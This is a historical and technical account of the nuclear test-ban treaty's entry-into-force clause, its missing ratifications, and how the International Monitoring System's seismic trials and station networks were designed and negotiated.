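# Building the nuclear test-ban monitoring system before the treaty entered into force

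## The treaty, its missing ratifications and the network it created

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, and states began to sign it two weeks later. Before it enters into force, 44 named states must also ratify it, which means completing their own domestic approval and depositing the result with the UN. Nine of them have not done so. The International Monitoring System (IMS), the worldwide network meant to verify the ban, consists of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, and more than nine in ten of these 337 facilities already work, according to CTBTO (2026).

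CTBTO stands for the organization in Vienna that will run the treaty once it is in force. For now, the abbreviation refers to the organization's Preparatory Commission, which the signatory states set up in November 1996 to build the verification system, and to the Commission's staff, the Provisional Technical Secretariat (the Secretariat).

### The ban and the need to verify it

Article I forbids every party to conduct a nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion", and obliges it to prevent such explosions anywhere under its control and to take no part in them elsewhere. This wording, as given in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), covers a blast to dig a canal as well as a weapon test. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) points out that the ban has no lower size limit. According to *The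 CTBT at 30* (2026), a talk by the head of the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, the five nuclear powers that signed in 1996 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) all understand the ban to forbid any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction. Experiments that stop short of such a reaction remain legal.

A 1963 treaty had already banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground, where a ban is hardest to check. A deeply buried explosion may show little at the surface, and from far away its tremor can be mistaken for an earthquake or a mining blast. Cheating also brings a considerable advantage, since tests let a state develop new warhead designs and trust that they work. A government that stopped testing while a rival continued in secret would fall behind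 without knowing it.

Only a few states could watch for tests with their own satellites and sensors. The Acronym's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) records that many non-aligned governments suspected that evidence gathered by the great powers would be biased. The negotiators' mandate accordingly called for a treaty that would be "multilaterally and effectively verifiable". Article IV provides for the IMS, a procedure for asking a state to explain a suspicious event, on-site inspections, and voluntary confidence-building measures. It requires this regime to be capable of verifying compliance "at entry into force", so somebody would have to design, pay for and test the network before the treaty had legal effect.

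### The entry-into-force clause

Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature.

These Annex 2 states had to meet two criteria. A state had to be a member of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, on 18 June 1996, and to have formally taken part in that year's session. It also had to appear in one of two International Atomic Energy Agency tables, which listed countries with nuclear power reactors (April 1996) and countries with research reactors (December 1995). A reactor served as a rough sign of nuclear know-how. Peru, Bangladesh and Zaire met both criteria, so the treaty could not enter into force without their ratification. All three have since ratified.

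Other arms control treaties had much looser conditions for entry into force. The 1963 treaty needed ratification only by its three negotiating powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 needed three named states and any 40 others, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 needed any 65. *Unfinished Business*, Rebecca Johnson's history for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), is the fullest account of why the test ban's conditions were stricter. Sweden's 1993 draft proposed 40 ratifications, including those of the five nuclear powers. Australia suggested any 60 and Japan 30. Britain, Russia and China insisted on a far stricter condition.

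A test ban mattered chiefly for the five recognized nuclear powers and for India, Israel and Pakistan, which were outside the NPT. Nearly every other state had already promised, under the NPT or a regional treaty, not to acquire nuclear weapons. Britain's ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that requiring only a set number of ratifications would not guarantee that any of the eight joined. But almost nobody wanted them named as a group. When Britain proposed a formula in March 1996 that amounted to doing so, India and Israel complained that it singled them out, while Japan and South Africa feared that it would give the three countries outside the NPT a kind of recognized nuclear status. A list based on reactors included the eight without singling them out, because it also included 36 other countries.

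States supported the strict rule for different reasons. China did not want to give up testing while India remained free to test. Russia seems to have cared mostly about China, and may have thought that China would not join without India. Egypt and other Arab states wanted Israel to be bound by the treaty. British officials apparently believed that a strict clause would reassure Pakistan, which would then sign and leave India embarrassingly isolated. In the end, Pakistan voted for the treaty but declined to sign it. It is unclear how many of these positions were fixed. According to UNIDIR's history, a former US official remembered a Russian memo suggesting that the five nuclear powers conclude the treaty among themselves. The British government softened its instructions at the end of June 1996, too late to change anything.

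Several delegations had seen the danger and proposed ways round a hold-out:

- The United States suggested a conference, two years after signature, at which states that had ratified could waive the remaining conditions, provided that all five nuclear powers were among them.
- Australia at one point proposed that each ratifying state could waive the list for itself.
- Austria wanted the ratifiers to be able to apply the treaty, or parts of it, provisionally. The United States objected that provisional application would lack the legal force to deal with a suspected violation or to send inspectors to an unwilling country.
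- Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch chairman of the talks, offered a staged formula on 20 June 1996. If the strict condition was still unmet after five years, 75 ratifications would suffice unless one of the ratifiers asked for a conference to decide the matter.

Britain and Russia immediately rejected Ramaker's formula. The part that survived is a conference, held about every two years, where states that have ratified the treaty discuss how to persuade the others to ratify.

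Only some of the looser entry-into-force clauses could have put the treaty in force long ago. Any version that required all five nuclear powers to ratify, including Sweden's draft and the American waiver, would still be blocked, because the United States and China have never ratified. A clause requiring only a set number of ratifications would have worked in principle, and Ramaker's staged formula might have too. Nobody can know whether China, Russia and Britain would have signed a treaty with such a clause.

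### India's refusal

India objected to the substance of the treaty as well as to the clause. In January 1996 it proposed that the ban should take effect only after all parties had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years. It argued that without such a timetable, a halt to testing would preserve the existing order, in which five states kept arsenals they had already perfected. Western delegations considered this a pretext and barely engaged with it. They had some reason to be suspicious because India had its own bomb programme, but many non-aligned states shared India's complaint about unequal obligations.

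The entry-into-force clause made matters worse. Ramaker's first full draft, of 28 May, tied entry into force to 37 states that would host either a main seismic station or a radionuclide laboratory of the monitoring network. The rationale was that a state willing to host a station had already partly committed itself. Scientists who had spent years recruiting hosts warned against letting this dispute put the network at risk. On 20 June India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that India would accept no language affecting its sovereign right to decide whether to join, and on 26 June India withdrew all its stations. Ramaker then used the reactor lists to select the required states, which still included India. UNODA's *History of the Treaty* also gives India's legal argument that such a clause was without precedent and contrary to customary international law.

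The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva works by consensus, so India was able to block the text there. Australia then took an identical text to the General Assembly in New York, where a majority was enough. The Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against and five abstentions. Article XIV remained unchanged, however, and because it requires India's ratification, India could still keep the treaty from entering into force indefinitely.

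### Nine missing states

By July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, up from 187 and 178 a year earlier. Tonga was the latest to ratify, which completed ratification in the Pacific region, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026). This did not bring the treaty closer to entry into force, because Tonga is not one of the 44 Annex 2 states whose ratification is required. So far, 35 of those states have ratified.

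India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed in the 1990s but have not ratified; the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, though it remains a signatory. According to an overview from around 2010 by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Pakistan has said it will sign once India does, and Egypt and Israel have both linked their ratification to a wider peace in the Middle East.

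The ban has held fairly well in practice. The CTBTO counts ten occasions of testing since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades, and only North Korea has tested this century. The treaty does not explain all of the decline, since the United States stopped testing in 1992, four years before the treaty opened for signature.

That restraint looks less secure than it did. In October 2025 President Donald Trump suggested that he would order US testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries. His administration has also said that it will not ask the Senate to approve ratification (Kimball, 2025, *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*). The United States has voted against the General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the treaty. In late 2025 Russia also threatened to resume testing, and both Russia and China deny Trump's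 charge that they have been testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). By September 2026 the United States had taken no active steps towards an explosive test that year, but the Arms Control Association believed that the White House was still exploring its options, and described progress on the nine ratifications as halted. Russia had withdrawn its own ratification in 2023, but on the treaty's thirtieth anniversary that month its foreign ministry placed the blame primarily on the United States (Sputnik, 2026).

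### Four ways to detect an explosion

The IMS combines four technologies, because an explosion leaves different traces depending on where it happens.

An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward, sending seismic waves through the Earth that sensitive instruments can record thousands of kilometres away. Differences in arrival time between stations give the location, and the pattern of the waves helps to distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, in which rock slips along a fault.

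An explosion in or near the sea produces sound that a deep layer of the ocean traps and carries across whole basins with little loss. A few hydroacoustic stations, using underwater microphones or seismometers on steep islands, can therefore monitor most of the world's oceans.

An explosion in the air creates a pressure wave. The part too low for humans to hear, called infrasound, fades slowly and travels very far. Groups of pressure sensors on the ground detect it and measure the direction it came from.

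**Radionuclide.** A nuclear explosion creates radioactive particles and gases. Stations downwind collect them by drawing large volumes of air through filters and gas traps. When a test is underground, the rock may hold back the particles, but xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything, can still seep out through cracks.

Waves from an explosion arrive within minutes or hours and show where and when it happened, but a large chemical blast produces them too. Radioactive traces can show that the explosion was nuclear, though they may take days or weeks to reach a station and sometimes never do. The treaty's Protocol divides the facilities as follows.

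| Type of facility | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 50 | Send data continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 120 | Supply data on request |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | Listen to the oceans |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | Record pressure waves in the air |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | Collect particles; 40 are also to have noble gas systems for xenon |
| Radionuclide laboratories | 16 | Analyse samples from the stations |
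| **Total** | **337** | |

By the end of June 2025, 301 of the 321 stations were installed, and the Secretariat had certified 292 as meeting the Commission's specifications. International trials held before 1996 had already done some of the seismic work.

### What "provisional" means

The monitoring system runs in what the Commission calls provisional operation. "Provisional" refers to its legal status, but the stations are permanent and record around the clock. The International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna processes their data and sends both the raw signals and the analysis to the signatories. Within hours of a suspected nuclear explosion, every signatory has an estimate of its place, time, depth and magnitude. Officially, the Commission is testing the system and preparing it for the treaty's entry into force, under powers the signatories gave it in a separate resolution.

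The monitoring system can operate provisionally, but no state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force, and the 51-member Executive Council that would have to approve one does not exist. In 2026 the United States alleged that China had conducted a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, which China denied. According to the Arms Control Association, the available data from the IMS and other civilian seismic networks are inconclusive. If the treaty had been in force, another party could have requested an on-site inspection.

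Between 1997 and 2025 the Commission's budgets totalled about $3.1 billion, roughly four-fifths of it for verification. The drafters required the system to be ready when the treaty entered into force, but they also allowed any one of 44 governments to delay that indefinitely by not ratifying. Until the treaty enters into force, it does not oblige any state to host a station, send data or pay. The network has nevertheless grown for almost three decades, with help from some of the governments holding up the treaty. The United States, for example, has supplied the data centre with software to analyse its signals.

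## Technical trials before there was a treaty

Before there was a treaty, seismologists from some thirty countries designed the seismic part of the IMS in Geneva over two decades and tried it out at their own stations. For most of that time, no test-ban negotiations were under way. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States held talks among themselves from 1977 to 1980, and multilateral negotiations began only in 1994.

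### From control posts to a standing group

In July 1958 experts from eight countries on both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to study whether a halt to testing could be verified. They agreed that the hard case was a contained underground explosion, which only seismic waves would reveal. Console (2025) describes the resulting plan in *The GSE Story*. It called for 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about ten seismic sensors. Even with this network, some earthquakes would look suspicious enough to need an inspection. Soviet experts expected about 20 a year and the Americans about 100.

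Nobody built the control posts, but several of the ideas lasted. Ringdal (1987) credits the conference with proposing a uniform worldwide network, an efficient system for exchanging data, and arrays, groups of closely spaced sensors whose signals are combined to detect weak tremors. The United States then spent about $450 million on seismology by 1970, according to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of the Norwegian institute where all three worked. The programme included 125 standard stations in more than 60 countries. The United States also paid for a very large array in Norway, where the geology is good for recording Soviet tests.

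Experts continued to meet occasionally in Geneva. After a meeting there in July 1973, two young Swedish defence researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate and a steady agenda. Sweden proposed one, and on 22 July 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE).

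The group had to specify a network of stations, the communications between them, and the data centres that would process their signals. This task was narrow enough that governments that disagreed about whether a ban could be verified, or whether they wanted one, could still send a seismologist. American, Soviet, British, Indian, Pakistani and Egyptian experts all attended in the first two years, and China took part by 1986. Members also stayed for a long time. Frode Ringdal of Norway was scientific secretary for all twenty years, and Dahlman was chairman from 1983. Much of the group's history comes from its own members, who remember it fondly, but the group openly described what went wrong in its reports at the time.

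### Readings by telex: GSETT-1

The group's first report, in March 1978, proposed using more than fifty existing observatories and dividing their data into two levels. Level I consisted of a few measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time, amplitude and frequency, which stations would send routinely. Level II was mainly the waveform, the full record of the ground's movement, which stations would send only on request, for events of particular interest. Japan worried that even Level I would overload the stations, while Sweden thought it contained too little to help identify an explosion.

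The messages were to travel over the telecommunication system that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) ran for weather reports. After two small trials in 1980 and 1981, the WMO allowed regular seismic traffic from December 1983. The first full test, GSETT-1 (Group of Scientific Experts' Technical Test), ran from 15 October to 14 December 1984, with 75 stations in 37 countries.

At most of these stations an analyst read the traces by eye and wrote the measurements on a worksheet. The basic set had 13 measurements, and a large, well-recorded event could yield more than 50. Staff then coded the results into a message, in some countries on punched paper tape, and passed it to the national weather centre for transmission. Temporary data centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington matched the arrival times from different stations and located each event. They issued a preliminary list of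 events after about a week and a final one after about two.

The Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986) reports that 74% of messages reached the data centres on the first attempt, and 83% after stations resent the missing ones. The rate was 96% for Europe and 40% for Peru. Poor organization was probably the main cause of the losses. Some countries had registered late or used the wrong message headers, and weather centres needed four to six weeks to change their routing, but the schedule allowed only two weeks for preparation. A few countries could hardly get any messages through, and nobody found out why.

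Japan had been right about the workload. Only 15 of the 75 stations tried to supply the longer set of measurements. Quarry blasts swamped several of them, and the station at Scott Base in Antarctica recorded 1,044 eruptions of Mount Erebus during the test. The group recommended digital recording, clearer instructions, at least six weeks of preparation and compulsory weekly traffic reports. The test's Australian coordinator, Peter McGregor, had relied on such reports to find the bottlenecks, although they were not part of the original plan.

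### From readings to waveforms: GSETT-2

A hand-measured reading contained only what the station's analyst had noticed. If the analyst missed a faint signal or misjudged its start, a data centre with only the reading had little chance of correcting the error. With the waveform, the centre's staff could remeasure the signal, look for others the station had missed, and compare traces from several stations. The group had known this in 1978, but telex lines were far too slow to carry waveforms routinely.

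By the mid-1980s digital recording and satellite links had largely removed that obstacle, but a political one remained. The Soviet Union and its allies had preferred to move in small steps, and in March 1986 delegations disagreed openly about the group's future. The Conference on Disarmament (1986) recorded that some held the group's work to be "organically linked" to progress on a treaty, while others replied that such matters lay outside its technical remit. If the first view had prevailed, the technical work might have stopped whenever the diplomacy did.

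The deadlock ended that July, when the Soviet ambassador, Victor Israelyan, proposed using modern communication links to exchange waveforms and processing them at international centres. Ringdal and colleagues connect the proposal with Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power the year before. After staying away for years, Soviet seismologists began to attend technical workshops outside Geneva, and several visited the Norwegian arrays in May 1987. The group then rewrote its design around exchanging both readings and waveforms, in a report published by the Conference on Disarmament (1989).

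GSETT-2 tested the new design for 42 days in the spring of 1991. With 60 stations in 34 countries, it had fewer participants than the first test but handled far more data. National data centres selected the signals and sent them to four international centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. The centres received about 65,000 readings and more than 80,000 waveform segments. Engineers installed a satellite link between Moscow and Washington a week after the test began, and from then on the connections between the four centres worked extremely well.

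The waveforms proved their worth. Analysts at the centres found several hundred signals that the stations had not reported, and they could estimate the depth of events better, which matters because a very deep event cannot be an explosion. But the summary that the Conference on Disarmament (1991) published two months later also lists many failures:

- About a fifth of the readings arrived after the deadline, and more than half matched no event that the centres could identify.
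- All four centres agreed on only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins.
- Those bulletins were generally a day or two behind their seven-day schedule, and a few were more than two weeks late.
- About half of the stations were in or near Europe, so the network picked up a great many European quarry blasts and had few stations in Africa and South America.
- The weather network, which some countries still depended on, coped poorly with large files.

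The group had also not yet studied how to use its data to tell an explosion from an earthquake, though in its summary it called this crucial for states that would have to judge compliance.

Running four centres side by side had been a sensible way to share responsibility among rivals, because no government had to trust a centre in another bloc. But it multiplied the cost, and the centres had to reconcile four different sets of results every day. The group concluded that a real monitoring system should have only one centre.

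### One data centre: GSETT-3

The third test used a single international centre instead of the second test's four. The planners divided the stations into alpha and beta stations, which became the treaty's primary and auxiliary stations. Because the alpha stations sent their data continuously, the centre no longer had to wait for national staff to pick out the interesting parts.

The centre also needed better software, because so many readings in 1991 had matched no event. Traditional programs started from an estimated location for an event and then searched for signals that fitted it. In 1989, NORSAR developed a method that instead covered the globe with a grid of points and continuously checked, for each point, whether enough stations had recorded signals at the times expected for an event there.

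GSETT-3 began full operation on 1 January 1995. Under a plan from August 1994, it was to have 58 alpha stations, which sent data continuously, and 93 beta stations. When the test ended five years later, 60 countries were taking part, with 90 beta stations but only 43 alpha stations, still about a quarter fewer than planned.

The new centre was in Arlington, Virginia, and its planners intended from the start that it would become the prototype for a treaty's data centre. It had about 50 full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year. The United States funded the centre through the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, which hired a contractor to write the software. The United States also paid for many of the communication links from stations abroad. About ten people from other countries worked alongside the American staff for various periods.

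Everything else depended on what each government chose to contribute, which made the arrangement fragile. ARPA paid most of the cost of collecting data from a group of arrays in northern Europe, and in the mid-1990s it signalled that this funding might fall. NORSAR, which ran the operation, believed its survival was at stake. Norway's foreign ministry rejected a first request for general funding, then provided the money from a programme for nuclear safety in the far north.

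The test continued after states had signed the treaty, while the Secretariat was setting up its own centre in Vienna. By early 2000 the Arlington centre had listed 99,212 events in its bulletins and had taken in data from hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide facilities as well as seismic ones. The United States donated the software to the Secretariat in a series of releases that ended in early 2002. Many of the people involved also moved to the Secretariat or to the Commission's working group on verification. NORSAR's chief analyst, Bernt Hokland, spent eight months in Arlington in 1995 and later seven years as a lead analyst in Vienna.

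### What the negotiators could use

When treaty negotiations opened in 1994, the group already had a detailed plan. It presented the design of GSETT-3 that March in the UN's 28-page *Report of the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts* (1994). According to Ringdal and colleagues, the negotiators saw that they could save a good deal of money by adopting the data centre concept directly. Once the Arlington centre was running, its budget and staffing also gave a real example of what such a centre required. Most of the primary seismic stations in the treaty came from GSETT-3, and the group drafted the list of auxiliary stations.

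The negotiators did not have the finished results of the full-scale test, GSETT-3. It began a year into the talks, and the group's final report on it is dated 15 August 1996, the day after Jaap Ramaker presented the last version of the treaty. The negotiators relied on the test's design, progress reports and their confidence in the people behind it. Many of the seismologists behind the test also sat on the expert group that advised on the monitoring system, under Peter Marshall of Britain. By then they had worked together for years, and disputes over GSETT-3 were rare and easily settled.

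The other three technologies had nothing comparable. Ringdal (1996) called seismic monitoring the most developed of the four and gave the GSE much of the credit. A few countries knew a lot about detecting infrasound, underwater sound or radioactive traces, but they had shared little of it. Marshall's group, which started work in late 1994, first had to establish what each method could do. It nevertheless agreed on all three networks in time for the treaty, largely by copying the seismic model. The two decades of seismic trials were therefore not strictly necessary for agreeing on a text, and they probably mattered more afterwards, because in 1997 the Secretariat could start with a seismic network and data centre that already worked.

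Talks on a ban became possible because the Cold War had ended and the Soviet Union and the United States had stopped testing. The technical trials could not make governments want a ban, and taking part did not commit a state to anything. Six of the nine countries whose ratifications are now missing contributed data to the 1984 test: Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan, the Soviet Union and the United States.

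## Choosing the technologies and the station list

When the test-ban talks opened in Geneva in January 1994, only the seismic part of a monitoring network had a worked-out design. Wolfgang Hoffmann, the German ambassador who chaired the working group on verification, began by asking the other delegations in writing what verification should achieve, which technologies it needed, what "cost-effective" meant, and whether the system should be able to grow later. According to UNIDIR, the replies showed wide support for seismic, radionuclide, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations, and for some form of on-site inspection.

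The Conference on Disarmament's *International Monitoring System Expert Group* (1995) described all four networks in March, and in August the experts agreed on 50 primary seismic stations. According to the Acronym Institute, there was substantial agreement by the end of the 1995 session on where to put the seismic, radionuclide and hydroacoustic stations. The draft treaty still had more than 1,200 pairs of brackets around disputed wording.

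### How small an explosion?

Peter Marshall, the British seismologist who led the technical work, had the experts design six possible networks. Each aimed to detect explosions of a given yield, the energy released, expressed as a weight of TNT. Four of the designs assumed 1 kiloton, the standard that most delegations expected to adopt. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.) The other two covered a laxer standard of 5 kilotons, which needed only about 25 primary seismic stations, and a stricter one of 100 tons, which needed at least 150, plus more stations of the other types. The negotiators chose the 1-kiloton standard and a network with 50 primary seismic stations.

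The number of stations rises like this because a smaller explosion sends out weaker waves, which fade into the background noise over a shorter distance. Several stations have to record an event to locate it, so they must be closer together. Halving the distance between stations takes four times as many, so going from 25 to 150 shortens the typical spacing by a factor of only about 2.4.

Some delegations worried that the five nuclear powers would treat the chosen yield as permission to test below it. Marshall replied that 1 kiloton was a practical measure for sizing the network and had nothing to do with what the treaty allowed. The experts expected the four technologies together to detect much smaller explosions, and a government planning a small test could not be sure of avoiding detection. UNIDIR credits Marshall with calming the discussion by explaining the cost and political consequences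 of each option, so that delegations with few scientists could understand what they were deciding.

### Why 11 stations for the oceans and 60 for the air

The four networks differ greatly in density. The table below divides the area each network must cover by its number of stations. The stations are unevenly spread, so the distances are only a rough guide.

| Network | Stations | Area to watch (million km²) | Area per station (million km²) | Rough spacing |
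|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 361 (oceans) | 33 | 5,700 km |
| Infrasound | 60 | 510 (whole Earth) | 8.5 | 2,900 km |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 510 (whole Earth) | 6.4 | 2,500 km |
| Primary seismic | 50 | 149 (land) | 3.0 | 1,700 km |

The oceans need the fewest stations because sound travels far along the deep ocean channel. The experts first favoured 16 stations: four for each of the Atlantic, Indian and Pacific oceans, one south of Africa to cover two oceans, and three auxiliary stations to locate events more precisely and to fill in if another station failed. That was too expensive, so the final list has 11 stations, only six of which use underwater microphones on fixed cables. The other five use seismometers near the shore, which need no cable out to sea.

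Air has no dependable channel for carrying sound. Winds and temperature bend infrasound differently from season to season, and gusts at a station can drown out a faint signal. A single station gives only the direction a sound came from, so locating the source requires bearings from two. Every part of the globe, including the open ocean, therefore needs more than one station within range. Most delegations settled early on a network of about 60 stations.

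For the radionuclide network, experts from two delegations studied how the wind would spread debris in different regions and weather conditions. They aimed for a 90% chance of detecting a 1-kiloton explosion within 14 days and concluded that this would take 70 to 80 stations and five to ten laboratories. The treaty provides for 80 stations and 16 laboratories.

### Satellites, radio pulses and aircraft

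In the first year the working group also considered satellites, ground-based optical sensors and ground-based sensors for the electromagnetic pulse, the burst of radio energy that a nuclear explosion gives off. The US Department of Energy's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation Technologies* (1994) lists both kinds of ground-based sensor among the options for monitoring a ban. UNIDIR records no real dispute over the optical sensors, which the treaty does not include. China, with support from Pakistan, pushed hard to include satellites and electromagnetic-pulse sensors in the network. It also wanted infrasound left out, arguing that the other two technologies would detect explosions high in the atmosphere or in space and make infrasound unnecessary.

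Cost was the main objection to satellites. Marshall calculated that a set of 18 would add $2.7 billion to the price of the network. By comparison, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reported an early estimate of $100 million for the start-up costs of the entire treaty organization. China proposed a much cheaper scheme, which was to put sensors on 45 of the 66 communications satellites Motorola was planning to launch, for about $50 million. Even if that figure was right, the treaty's coverage of space would have depended on a private company's launch plans.

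Most delegations also thought a treaty-owned satellite system would be redundant because the organization could get any information it needed from national and commercial satellites. The United States had used satellites to monitor the 1963 treaty (National Academies, *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring*, 1997). But relying on national satellites favoured the few states that had them, and those states could decide what to share.

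States also disagreed about whether a government could demand an on-site inspection based on "national technical means", the diplomatic term for its own satellites and other technical intelligence. China, India and Pakistan objected, saying that they had been the target of accusations that nobody could check. Chinese officials alluded several times to the *Yin He*, a Chinese ship that US personnel had searched in 1993 for chemical weapon ingredients bound for Iran, without finding any. The United States was confident in its own intelligence and wanted to be able to use it.

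The treaty largely follows the United States' position. Its text, published by CTBTO (2023), lets a state base an inspection request on data from the network, technical information from national means, or both. The information must be technical, so an informant's report does not qualify, and the state must have obtained it in line with international law, including respect for sovereignty. States without satellites have equal access to everything the common network records, but no right to see another government's images.

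The electromagnetic-pulse sensors came closer to acceptance. China proposed about 60 of them, at relatively low cost, and several other delegations were interested. But lightning also produces radio pulses and would have set off many false alarms. China believed software could tell lightning from nuclear explosions, but other experts doubted it. Once China accepted that the network would have no satellites, it and Pakistan dropped their opposition to infrasound.

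Russia proposed a different way to save money, using three specially equipped aircraft and far fewer ground radionuclide stations. It argued that violations would be rare, so running a full network permanently made little sense. The aircraft could fly to the area of a suspicious event and sample the air at several heights. Other delegations asked who would own, equip and fly the aircraft, and whether they would arrive in time. Russia dropped the idea in early 1996 as part of a bargain over seismic stations near test sites.

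### Xenon equipment at half the stations

Every delegation in the radionuclide expert group except China's eventually wanted the stations to detect noble gases, such as xenon, as well as particles. Detecting gas within about ten days could settle an ambiguous case early, and it would make it harder for a government to hide a test by muffling it in a large cavern.

China replied that the benefit was hard to judge and the extra cost considerable. In its view, gas sensors would help with underground or underwater tests only if they were very close to the site. It suggested leaving the question for later and letting inspectors look for gas at the site of a suspected test. But the most useful isotope, xenon-133, loses half its radioactivity about every five days. Only about a seventh is left after two weeks, and an inspection team might well arrive later than that.

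In the final round of concessions, China accepted a draft by Ramaker that put noble gas systems at 40 of the 80 stations. UNIDIR gives no technical calculation for the number, which looks like a political compromise. The treaty requires 40 stations to be able to detect noble gases when it enters into force, and a conference of the parties is to approve the Preparatory Commission's choice of stations. At its first regular annual session, the conference is then to decide on a plan for extending the equipment to the whole network. The conference cannot meet until the treaty is in force, so the decision about the other 40 stations is still pending.

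### The two-tier seismic network

The negotiators kept the two tiers of seismic stations used in GSETT-3. The primary stations detect events, and recordings from the auxiliary stations then improve the location and provide more information about the source. A single network with enough stations to detect events and locate them precisely would have been expensive, because every station would have needed high-grade equipment and a permanent link to the data centre. Most of the auxiliary stations were already part of national or academic observatories, and their hosts would pay for upkeep.

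Some experts thought that up to 100 auxiliary stations would be enough, while others wanted between 100 and 150. *Recommendation on Auxiliary Seismic Stations for the IMS Network* (Mykkeltveit and Kradolfer, 1995) describes how planners and evaluators in the Group of Scientific Experts compared designs with 75, 100, 130 and 150 stations. The goal was to locate an event within an area of less than 1,000 square kilometres, equivalent to a circle with a radius of about 18 kilometres. The treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, so a less precise location could leave inspectors searching the wrong place.

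Locations are also more accurate when stations surround an event, so the evaluators divided the compass around each point on Earth into eight sectors and counted how many contained a station. They considered five or more sectors good.

- With 100 auxiliary stations, simulations met the location goal in the interior of every large landmass except Antarctica, but often missed it near coasts and at sea. The average number of sectors covered was between four and five.
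- With 130, nearly all land met the goal and the average rose above five. Many of the additional stations were on islands.
- With 150, the improvement over 130 was marginal and perhaps not worth the money.

Mykkeltveit and Kradolfer warned that the simulations were optimistic, partly because they assumed a perfectly calibrated network. The two also expected the hydroacoustic stations to fill some of the gaps at sea, although nobody had yet calculated how much. The treaty's figure of 120 stations lies in the range where adding more was starting to bring less benefit.

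### Bargaining over sites

The experts looked for auxiliary sites in earthquake zones, in mining areas with large blasts, and in places that the primary stations did not surround well. They also preferred existing stations. Of the 130 sites on the November 1995 list, about 90 had digital stations and about a dozen more had analogue ones that would need upgrading. Using existing stations saved time and money but favoured countries that had invested in seismology. SIPRI noted during the talks that NATO countries wholly or partly owned most of the facilities likely to be involved.

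Geography also favored a few countries, because the network needed air samples from the middle of the oceans and from Antarctica, where several old colonial powers had territory or bases. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Russia and the United States are responsible for 40 of the 80 radionuclide stations, including those at Tristan da Cunha, Kerguelen and Wake Island.

Some governments disliked the expense of hosting a station or did not want sensors near sensitive sites, while others saw a station as a way into international research. The treaty added a political incentive to host, because each region fills at least a third of its seats on the Executive Council with states chosen on criteria that include their relevant nuclear capabilities and the number of monitoring facilities they have.

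The sharpest dispute came in January 1996, when the network seemed almost settled. Russia asked for four more seismic and radionuclide stations near the main test sites of the nuclear powers. It complained that its own site, Novaya Zemlya, was watched more closely than the American site in Nevada. Russian officials later explained that their view of the network had changed because the Western powers had decided, without them, to ban even the smallest nuclear explosions. They now wanted to be sure that nobody could carry out tests of less than a kiloton at an existing site.

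China objected more loudly than the United States did. It argued that its test site at Lop Nur was already more closely monitored than the global average, and that verification had to treat all states equally. The United States negotiated a solution in which one American station moved from California to Nevada, and a station in Kazakhstan was to get better equipment and a new site closer to the Chinese border. China refused to relocate any station on its territory and then stayed out of the discussion, which allowed the Kazakh move to go ahead without its explicit consent.

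China's auxiliary stations also changed. The November 1995 list had seven, including two in Xinjiang, the region that contains Lop Nur. The treaty has four, none of them in Xinjiang. It is unclear whether China insisted on this or the experts had other reasons.

India's stations disappeared for a different reason: India withdrew them in June 1996. An Indian diplomat, Ajit Kumar, had helped oversee the seismic negotiations in 1994, and the experts' list of November 1995 had included New Delhi, Hyderabad and Shillong. After the withdrawal, the drafters could not name an Indian site. Number 39 on the treaty's list of auxiliary stations falls between Iceland and Indonesia, where India would be alphabetically, but its responsible state, location and coordinates are all listed as "to be determined". Radionuclide station number 35, between Iceland and Iran, is blank in the same way. These blank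 entries preserved the agreed totals of 120 auxiliary and 80 radionuclide stations.

### A list with the force of a treaty

The station lists are in Annex 1 to the treaty's Protocol, which is legally part of the treaty. Governments could therefore be certain what they had agreed to, including which stations would stand near their borders, but the network became hard to alter. The technical requirements for the equipment are in operational manuals, which the treaty organization's staff will be able to revise with the Executive Council's approval.

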